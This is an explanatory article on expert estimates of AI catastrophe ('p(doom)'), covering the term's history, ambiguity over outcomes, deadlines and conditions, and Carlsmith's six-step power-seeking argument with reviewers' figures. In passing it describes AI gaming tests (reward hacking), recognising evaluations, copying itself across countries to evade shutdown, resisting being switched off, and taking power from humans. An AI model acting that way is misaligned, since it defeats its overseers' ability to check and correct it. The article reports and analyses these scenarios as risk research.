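# Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe from misalignment, and the difficulty of communicating them

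## What a probability of AI catastrophe is and where the practice began

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate, usually a percentage, of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could not recover. It is informally called p(doom), where "p" is the mathematical notation for probability and "doom" is whatever outcome the speaker has in mind. AI executives, researchers and forecasters state such figures in interviews, surveys and social media posts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describes p(doom) as a subjective probability that has no standard method of calculation.

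### What people fear

Many of the figures reflect a worry that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will pursue ends their developers did not intend. An aligned system's behaviour and goals accord with what its developers and users intend and with human welfare. For example, a programmer might ask an AI system to repair a faulty program and plan to judge the repair by running automatic tests. An aligned system would find and fix the fault, but a misaligned one might edit the tests or write code that returns the right answers only for those tests. The tests would then pass even though the program was still broken.

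An AI system could behave as in the example without malice. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding a result they can measure, such as a passed test, as a stand-in for what they want, such as a working program. A system can learn to get the reward without doing what the developers want. Researchers call this reward hacking, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it has become a leading concern among people who design tests of AI systems. Models can now also often detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Ending humanity would take far more than cheating on a test, and much of the disagreement over p(doom) is about whether a future system could do it.

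Loss of control would be one stage on that path. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An example would be a system that has copied itself onto computers in a dozen countries, so that switching off the original would not stop it. For such a scenario to occur, they write, a system must be capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Misalignment mainly affects the propensity. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems could not yet cause such a scenario. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeated that judgement in September, but added that some recent incidents with AI agents resembled what people fear.

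Humans could lose control of AI without dying. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even if humans could never regain control, the outcomes would range in severity from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

Some of those results would still be existential catastrophes, because the term covers both human extinction and a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Grey and Segerie class the Black Death as catastrophic, since it killed about a third of Europe's people but Europe recovered, and they reserve "existential" for events that make recovery impossible. If humanity lived indefinitely under machines it could not remove, that would be an existential catastrophe even if the machines had killed nobody. The permanence is also why people ask for a probability in advance. A society can learn from the first accident with most dangers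 and write better rules, but after an existential catastrophe nobody would be in a position to do so.

All of this concerns misalignment, where a system does what nobody wanted. AI could also lead to catastrophe through misuse, where a person wants the harm and the system helps. For example, someone who wants to cause an epidemic might ask an AI system how to make a pathogen more contagious and get a useful answer. The two are usually distinguished by whose purpose the harm serves, though a system that helps a mass murderer is arguably not aligned with human welfare either. In misuse, as Grey and Segerie put it, the system may work exactly as designed. The distinction matters in practice because restricting who may use a powerful system can reduce misuse but does very little about a system with unwanted aims of its own.

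Some cases fit neither description. Grey and Segerie retell a scenario in which companies automate one department at a time, for sensible commercial reasons, until machines trade with each other too quickly for any manager to follow and the economy can no longer run without the machines. No single system has to misbehave for this to happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out more generally that writers usually discuss loss of control together with misalignment, although humans could lose control in many other ways.

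People who state a p(doom) do not always say which of these dangers they have counted. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 per cent. One of his inputs was a better than even chance that AI systems or humans would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. A combined estimate like this is reasonable, but it does not show how much of the 20 per cent comes from misalignment.

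### What sort of number it is

Readers can't tell from a percentage alone how someone arrived at it, so it helps to compare three people who quote odds for a living.

The first runs a casino. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets of equal size, so if the wheel is fairly made, the ball has a 1 in 37 chance of landing in any given pocket. Anyone can work this out from the wheel's construction without watching it spin.

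Insurers estimate probabilities by counting past cases, because they can't work out from a car's design how often 20-year-old drivers will crash it. If 100,000 young drivers made 4,000 claims last year, the rate was 4 per cent, which is a good estimate for next year as long as next year's drivers and roads are much like last year's. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives the odds of dying in a plane crash as another example, based on more than a century of aviation records.

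A doctor may see a patient with a combination of symptoms that she has never met and that appears only a handful of times in the journals. When the family asks about the chances, she says perhaps one in five. With no table to consult, she relies on her understanding of how the disease works, some cases that partly resemble this one, and her experience of being wrong. A colleague with the same notes might say one in three without either of them having made an arithmetic mistake. Her one in five is a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something.

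P(doom) is a judgement like the doctor's, but with less evidence behind it. The doctor has seen other patients recover or die and has adjusted her opinions accordingly, and her hospital could check her old prognoses against what happened. Nobody has a record of civilisations that built machines cleverer than themselves, so estimates of AI risk depend, in Grey and Segerie's account, on theoretical arguments, expert judgement and reasoning about situations that have never occurred.

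Some people who give these estimates say they rest on intuition. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling", as Axios reports. In a BBC interview that Harford (2026) cites in *The problem with P(doom)*, Hinton called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

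A person can, without contradiction, hold a belief with some strength and know that the exact figure has little basis.

Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, and she is right that nobody has measured it. Grey and Segerie accept this but still regard expert estimates as useful for setting priorities and policy. The two sides disagree about how much a judgement is worth when there are no data to check it against. People trust a doctor's judgement partly because of her record, and experts have no such record of predicting AI catastrophe.

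### From a forum comment to general use

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a sceptical comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and, often, on the dangers of AI. Tyler wondered why p(doom) "has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and suggested that people who predict the end of the world may be after attention. He meant doom in general, not specifically from AI. One of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, who, Tyler wrote, had drawn notice by mentioning a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final Century* (2003). What "doom" covered was already unclear in this first use, because Rees had written about whether "our present civilisation on Earth" would survive to the end of the century, and a civilisation can collapse without the species dying out.

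The expression caught on among AI researchers and among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, whose members like to attach numbers to their beliefs. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, relaying a New York Times account, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his own figure above 95 per cent. The shorthand did little harm within these groups, because people who compared numbers could then compare their reasons.

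People outside the field began to hear estimates of this probability in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and in May Hinton left Google and warned publicly about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside threats like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 names and noted that Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed.

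The statement, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed in full, gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about. According to its preamble, it was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and its vagueness helped with that. Shendruk's table of published figures lists Altman's estimate as above zero and that of Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as above 80 per cent, yet both could endorse the statement. It is good evidence that the heads of three leading laboratories took extinction seriously enough to say so in public, but it is no evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

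The numbers reached a wider readership in December 2023, when Kevin Roose wrote about p(doom) in the New York Times and called it, in words that Shendruk quotes, a "morbid new statistic that is sweeping Silicon Valley". The word "statistic" was misleading, because nobody had counted anything. A day later Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the term to lay readers as a score out of 100, and the writer gave a personal score of "maybe 0.05". That is one chance in 2,000 on a scale of 100, but one in 20 on the scale from 0 to 1 that mathematicians use. The article was mostly a joke, but readers could not tell which scale the writer meant.

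The subject stayed remote for most people until September 2026. That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned with a warning. According to Fortune (2026), the claim had circulated for years among researchers and on effective-altruist forums, and senators were now repeating it. Two weeks later, Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in the Financial Times. Some reports got the details wrong. Shendruk gave the deadline as 2030, and L'Express attributed the figure to Coxon.

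Among the published estimates that Grey and Segerie list, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the probability at zero, LeCun puts it below 0.01 per cent, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99 per cent. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's figures differ by a factor of about ten thousand, and two insurers with the same accident records could not disagree that much for long.

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, observes that people who argue about "doom" may really be arguing about whether present methods can produce human-level AI at all, how quickly such a system would surpass humans, or how hard it would be to align, and that they talk past each other when they do not say which. Even when two speakers mean the same event, it is unclear whether either figure deserves trust, because the event has never happened and the forecasters have no record of predicting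 it. Listeners may also understand a figure differently from the speaker. Axios suggests that 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but a passenger who heard the same figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane.

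## Which event, by when, and on what conditions

In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that his p(doom) was about 12 per cent. A listener with a p(doom) of about 60 per cent posted a comment disagreeing with him. Yet they gave similar estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2050, at least 9 per cent for Buterin and 10 per cent for the listener. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least 75 per cent of Buterin's p(doom) (9 divided by 12) but only about 17 per cent of the listener's. They disagreed mainly about the chance of disasters that come later or leave people alive.

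Two people can give very different figures and still agree on how likely extinction is by 2050, or give the same figure and mean different things by it. To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know which outcome each speaker means, what would cause it, when it would happen by, what conditions the estimate assumes, and whether the speaker has adjusted the figure towards other people's opinions.

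### What happens

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, has been unusually explicit about which outcomes his estimates cover. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and in April 2023 he answered several versions of the question separately. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out his figures. In these estimates, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete, and a takeover means AI systems end up in control instead of humans.

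| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% that AI built by humans takes over; 7% that it does not, but that smarter AI which it builds does so later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within the same 10 years | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths for other reasons; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

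The rows overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together. Only 11 of the 22 percentage points for takeover involve most humans dying in the first ten years. Christiano used "most" to mean more than half, so even the 20 per cent is not an estimate of extinction.

A writer could reasonably quote Christiano's p(doom) as 20, 22 or 46 per cent, depending on which event counts as doom. In March 2023 *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed him at 10 to 20 per cent, and in May a newspaper headline put his estimate of "doom" at 50 per cent. He may not have changed his mind, since the lower figure is close to his estimates for takeover and mass death and the higher one is close to his estimate for a damaged future. He warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33 per cent one day and 66 the next.

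Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, puts the chance that AI takes control at 70 per cent. Some coverage in 2026 misreported this as the chance of extinction. If a takeover killed most people about half the time, as in Christiano's figures, a 70 per cent chance of takeover would mean about a 35 per cent chance of mass death.

A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined two speakers to show how different definitions of doom can hide agreement. Both think that humans will very probably lose power to AI, and neither expects AI to kill everyone. One counts loss of power as doom and says 90 per cent, while the other counts only killing everyone and says 5 per cent. They then argue about the numbers, although they expect the same future. They actually disagree about whether having the technology justifies accepting that future, and they may never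 discuss it.

The opposite mistake, assuming that people who give the same figure agree, may be more harmful in practice. A comment on *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same figure, one of whom fears that AI will kill everyone while the other fears a gradual loss of human power in which nobody dies and people may even live very well. They would probably want governments to do different things.

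### What causes it

An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum puts p(doom), defined as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, at 2.6 per cent. The essayist also estimates a chance of about 8 per cent that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the essayist was fairly relaxed about AI, despite the essayist's view that the other dangers are about three times as likely.

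Christiano's 9 per cent for deaths without a takeover also mostly covers people using AI against each other. He wrote that only his 15 per cent guess, for a takeover by AI that humans build, had much to do with his day job, and that he had thought about the rest only in passing. An alignment researcher's figure may therefore rest partly on expertise and partly on a non-expert's opinion about war.

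Some speakers exclude certain causes from their estimates. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an audience in Delhi in October 2026 that there is a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. According to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, he meant that AI would do so without anyone instructing it to. That excludes cases such as a terrorist asking AI for help with a pathogen, so an estimate that covers both should be higher than Turner's, other things being equal.

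### By when

Hubinger did give a deadline, writing "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, in the post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Coxon had written that people in the industry believed AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The mistaken deadline of 2030 may come from confusing these similar phrases. The mistake more than doubles the implied risk per year, because it puts the same 10 per cent into about four years instead of ten.

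To compare estimates with different deadlines, the simplest method is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the chance of disaster in a decade is 10 per cent, the chance of getting through the decade is 0.9. The yearly chance of getting through is then the number whose tenth power is 0.9, which is about 0.9895, and the yearly risk is what remains:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05 per cent a year.

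There are 74 years, or 7.4 decades, between 2026 and 2100. If the rate lasted that long, the total would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54, or about 54 per cent.

On this assumption, someone who says "10 per cent" about the next decade and someone who says "54 per cent" about the century hold the same view. A short deadline has the opposite effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that figure from a lecture Christiano gave in November 2026. It looks like Hubinger's number, but 10 per cent every year would come to about 65 per cent over a decade. (Christiano was also talking about a takeover, which people could survive.)

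A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for asteroid strikes, because conditions change little from one year to the next, but it is doubtful for AI. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) distinguishes the risk of disaster per decade or half-century from the risk per event, such as a particular invention. If most of the danger comes with the arrival of superintelligence (AI smarter than even the best human minds), the yearly risk could be close to zero until shortly before it arrives, very high for a few years, and low again afterwards if humans have kept control. Christiano said in 2023 that almost all of the probability he gave to an AI takeover fell within ten years of building powerful AI.

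Suppose someone thinks that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the next decade, that it is certain to arrive by 2100, and that its arrival carries a 20 per cent risk of immediate disaster. Their probability of disaster is 10 per cent for the next decade, as in the calculation above, but 20 per cent by 2100, rather than 54. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that a person can believe both that today's language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that whatever does reach it will be hard to align. That person would give a low probability of disaster by 2030 and a high one by 2100.

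Some deadlines don't correspond to a date. The ten years in Christiano's 2023 breakdown start when somebody builds powerful AI, so if that happened in 2045, a disaster in 2054 would count under his deadline but come too late for a forecast about 2050. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions a period of "two to 10 years" alongside his estimate of 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). He means the time in which human actions will settle the outcome, and he gives no date for the deaths.

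### On what conditions

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. In his Time essay of 3 October 2026, Irving wrote that he believed there was about a 50 per cent chance "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". As worded, this estimate is unconditional, so it already accounts for the possibility that nobody ever builds such systems. In a post on X later that month, he gave 50 per cent if superintelligence is created. Both figures can't be exactly right unless superintelligence is certain, though the difference hardly matters at Irving's level of precision. In the podcast episode *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years but allows that it could take 10 to 20.

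The condition matters much more for someone who doubts that superintelligence is close. Suppose she accepts that there is a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying by 2040 if somebody builds superintelligence before then, but thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that anybody will. Her probability of everyone dying by this route is

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 per cent.

She still has to add the risk in the other 60 per cent of futures. If she puts that at 2 per cent, it adds 1.2 points (0.02 × 0.6), and her total is 21.2 per cent. She would also have to be careful about the date, because superintelligence built in December 2039 might not kill anyone until 2041.

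Speakers also make assumptions about what people will do to prevent the disaster. Turner said his one-in-three estimate "depends on what we do next", and that his talk was about what would happen if developers carried on as they are. If governments listened to him and restricted AI, and everyone lived, that would not make his estimate wrong.

In a discussion of his 2023 figures, Christiano said that his 15 per cent probability of a takeover by AI that humans build would rise to about 50 per cent if nobody tried to prevent one. Another participant put the chance of disaster above 95 per cent if attempts to govern AI proved inadequate. Christiano thought the gap between 50 and 95 reflected a real disagreement about the technology, because he saw no good grounds for confidence that the problem would be hard to solve. But their conditions also differed slightly, since Christiano was imagining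 no effort and the other participant was imagining inadequate efforts. Christiano himself doubted that the idea of "no effort" was fully coherent.

*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios quotes Christiano as writing that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. The word "expect" suggests a probability above a half, but this is not directly comparable with his earlier 22 per cent, which allowed for whatever safety work people would manage to do. The 2026 sentence assumes that they do not manage enough. He has clearly become more worried about the next few years, since he says that he "now" believes in the near-term risk. It is harder to tell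 whether his overall probability of a takeover has risen, and by how much.

An estimate can lose its condition when it is reported, as happened with Christiano's November lecture. According to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, Christiano said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He also gave maybe 20 per cent to misalignment stopping his listeners from going about life normally within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. Wilkins opens the article by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". This omits the condition on the coin flip and adds the one-year deadline that Christiano had attached to the 20 per cent. In the same lecture he gave 10 per cent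 for a takeover in the next year, and all three figures are compatible.

### Whose opinion it is

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Hinton said he personally thought the risk was above 50 per cent, but that 10 to 20 per cent was more plausible once he took account of people who think it is lower. The higher figure is his independent impression, based on his own assessment of the arguments. The lower one is an all-things-considered estimate, which also treats other informed people's opinions as evidence. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes his 2024 remarks on his personal estimate.

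If an expert's equally knowledgeable colleagues have looked at the same arguments and are less alarmed, they may have noticed something the expert missed. An expert who then moves towards their estimates is not being dishonest or timid, and the resulting all-things-considered estimate is normally the better one to act on.

However, estimates that experts have adjusted towards each other's views are worse to collect than their independent impressions. If two researchers have independent impressions of 60 and 10 per cent, and each moves halfway towards the other, both will say 35 per cent. A journalist who interviews them separately will report that two experts arrived at the same figure, although they disagree sharply and neither finds 35 per cent convincing on the arguments. If the journalist then averages in the estimate of a third person who has read about the first two, he counts their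 opinions again. Christiano tried to discourage this by telling readers that he would not recommend deferring to his 15 per cent, let alone to his other figures.

When Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", he was judging the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Hubinger's figure for that event was already in the news. Hinton's 50 per cent in 2024 was for the existential threat in general, a broader category, so he had not lowered his estimate. Axios nonetheless describes his 10 to 20 per cent as a figure for extinction and puts it alongside Amodei's 25 per cent, which was for things going "really, really badly".

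### Whether to drop the term

Isaac King thinks people who want to reduce the risk from AI should stop saying "p(doom)", because the term is ambiguous and persuades nobody. He argues that most people find it strange to state explicit probabilities, and strange to claim that AI will kill everyone, so a listener who hears the two together will tend to reject both. Opponents can also dismiss the number as made up, which leads to an argument about the philosophy of probability instead of one about AI. He says campaigners persuaded the world to worry about nuclear war and climate change while mostly keeping their numerical estimates to academic settings.

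King also complains that some people in the AI safety community use a high p(doom) to signal membership, which gives them a reason unrelated to evidence to name a high number. He says it also gives outsiders a convenient group of "doomers" to mock. He recommends describing the exact event to people who are comfortable with probability and using ordinary language, such as "it's risky", with everyone else.

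He labels all this "complete speculation", and the claims about persuasion are the least secure part. One commenter replied that the belief that AI might kill everyone sets the group apart far more than any jargon does. The commenter also doubted that plain words would avoid the argument, because someone will answer "it's risky" by saying that all technologies are risky and humanity is still here, and it is hard to respond without saying how risky AI is.

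Another reader argued that nobody can claim to know p(doom) to better than a factor of ten, so an estimate of 10 per cent could mean anything from about nothing to certainty. This applies the factor to the probability, which doesn't work near 100 per cent. It is better to apply it to the odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by ten gives 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent, and dividing them by ten gives 1 to 90, or about 1 per cent. This range is very wide, but it excludes near-certainty and chances far below 1 per cent.

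If the odds could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, an estimate of 10 per cent becomes a range of roughly 1 to 53 per cent. LeCun's estimate of 0.01 per cent becomes roughly 0.001 to 0.1 per cent, which is well below that range. So even a rough number can help readers tell someone who thinks the danger is negligible from someone who thinks it is serious, while "it's risky" might not. It can't help them tell 10 per cent from 30, because those ranges mostly overlap, so arguments between people who hold those two figures are rarely worth having.

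Irving's 50 per cent is best read as the midpoint of a wide range. According to Glavred's Russian-language news report *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he explained that he used to answer "10 to 90 per cent" because he could not be more exact, and later decided that the honest answer was the average. The number he gave people became much more precise, although his belief had not changed.

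King is right that people should drop the bare term "p(doom)" when they want to compare estimates or act on them, but that isn't a reason to drop the estimates too. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* takes a similar view, arguing that people who work on preventing an AI takeover need at least a rough probability of one under different conditions, but that p(doom) lumps together takeover, extinction and the loss of everything valuable about the future.

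### A complete estimate

A speaker can supply everything a listener needs in two sentences:

> As of [date], I think there is a [x] per cent chance that [cause] will lead to [outcome] by [deadline], assuming [conditions]. This is [my own impression / my estimate after allowing for what others think].

An invented example is: "As of October 2026, I think there is an 8 per cent chance that more than half of all humans will die because of a misaligned AI system by the end of 2036, assuming governments do not limit AI development. This is my own impression. After allowing for colleagues who are less worried, I would say 4 per cent."

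Hubinger's post specifies more of this than most. The outcome is the death of all humans, the deadline is 2036, and "I personally think" suggests an independent impression. He also said that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, so he probably had misalignment in mind, but he did not say whether he was also counting misuse. He also did not say whether the figure assumes that companies continue as they are or allows for the chance that somebody stops them. Comparing his figure with Turner's one in three would require knowing both.

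## Figures built by multiplying steps

People who state a p(doom) usually give one number and no working. A few have shown how they reached theirs by splitting the catastrophe into steps, estimating the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying. Forecasters call this decomposition. For three steps, A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

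The multiplication rule holds for any events, so people argue about which numbers to put into it and whether the steps cover every way the catastrophe could happen.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the fullest example. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that misaligned AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he considered would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion and military strategy. They would also make plans to achieve goals and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Such a system could have a reason to seek power even if nobody gave it that aim, because power helps with most goals. For example, an AI system that runs a factory will miss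 its production target if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them.

| Step, by 2070 | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
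| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six steps.

The two estimates of 40 per cent lower the total most. If both of those steps were certain, the total would be 32 per cent. For the first, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power, but that developers might only need one that behaved well in the circumstances it actually met. He also expected ordinary testing to catch many of the systems that behaved badly. For the second, he thought that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, was still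 far short of humanity losing control of everything, and that the world might correct the problem before then.

Multiplication makes the total very sensitive to the estimate for each step. Six steps at 90 per cent each give a total of 53 per cent, more than 30 times the 1.6 per cent from six steps at 50 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own steps, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. That much error matters little for some uses of the number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), for example, concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies heavy spending on AI safety.

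In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The note gives no reasons, but expecting powerful AI sooner could not explain the rise by itself. Even if he had become certain of the first step, the total would have been only 7.9 per cent with the other steps unchanged. In replies to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which appear in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith wrote that he had been thinking about revising the fifth step, because a trillion dollars of damage and humans losing power might occur together more often than he had allowed. Doubling that step from 40 to 80 per cent would by itself bring the total to 10.3 per cent. Such a revision may explain part of the increase, though this is a guess.

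### What other people put in the same boxes

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the draft, and Carlsmith published a dozen of their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked about the same six steps in a survey of superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been measured as unusually accurate. The table gives everyone's answers in per cent, with the steps in the same order as before.

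| | Can build | Incentives | Hard to align | $1tn damage | Humans lose power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
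| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

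Soares merged several of the steps, so his estimates don't fit in the table, but his total was at least 77 per cent. An anonymous computer scientist's total was below 0.001 per cent, though he or she may have misread one of the questions.

Soares's and Thorstad's estimates differ by a factor of almost four million. Most of the gap between Thorstad and everyone else comes from two steps. He gave a 0.1 per cent chance that alignment would be much harder and a 0.5 per cent chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into humanity losing power. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 per cent for both, his total would have been 0.7 per cent, higher than Aschenbrenner's. Thorstad thought that Carlsmith needed a stronger positive argument for why AI systems would seek power at all. That is a fair complaint, but giving a probability of 0.1 per cent means expecting to be wrong about once in a thousand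 such judgements, which is a lot of confidence about machines that nobody has built.

Wallace and the software engineer both put the risk at 2 per cent, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought that people would probably not be able to build such systems by 2070, but his other numbers imply a risk of about 17 per cent if they can. The engineer thought that people almost certainly would be able to, but put the risk in that case at only about 2.5 per cent, mainly because he expected small accidents to prompt people to fix the problem before a large one. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow, Wallace should therefore become very worried and the engineer should hardly change his mind. The overall figures alone would not have shown this difference, which is probably the best argument for writing the steps down.

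The widest disagreement, leaving out Thorstad, is about whether a very damaging failure would become a total one. Estimates range from 5 per cent for the superforecasters to 95 per cent for Kokotajlo. Aschenbrenner thought correcting a misaligned system would be fairly easy, because it would face rival AI systems, people who could cut off its computing power, and defenders with their own AI. Soares doubted there would be much time for correction, because he thought an AI system that can do a trillion dollars of damage is already close to being able to kill everyone. He therefore expected few systems to do that much damage without also killing everyone.

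Soares also doubted that people would learn from a warning, noting that Covid had cost about ten trillion dollars without ending risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had provoked a strong reaction. If an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anybody stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely that a system would be dangerous enough to cause it without being dangerous enough to do worse.

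The superforecasters found the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith says he moved somewhat in their direction, but not far, because he had not found their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how much their track record mattered for such long-range questions, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He was especially reluctant to defer on the last step, to which they gave 40 per cent and he gave 95, because whether a permanent AI takeover would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and skill at predicting elections and wars doesn't obviously help answer it.

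Their answers also show how much the wording of a step can matter. They gave an 80 per cent chance that Carlsmith's type of system would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The definitions differ, but it is hard to say whether they differ enough to explain such a large gap. Using the lower number for the first step would halve the final probability.

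### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating probabilities tends to go wrong, and named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists the stages that have to happen, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies, and gets a small number. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, someone who looks hard enough for stages can get a small number for almost any claim.

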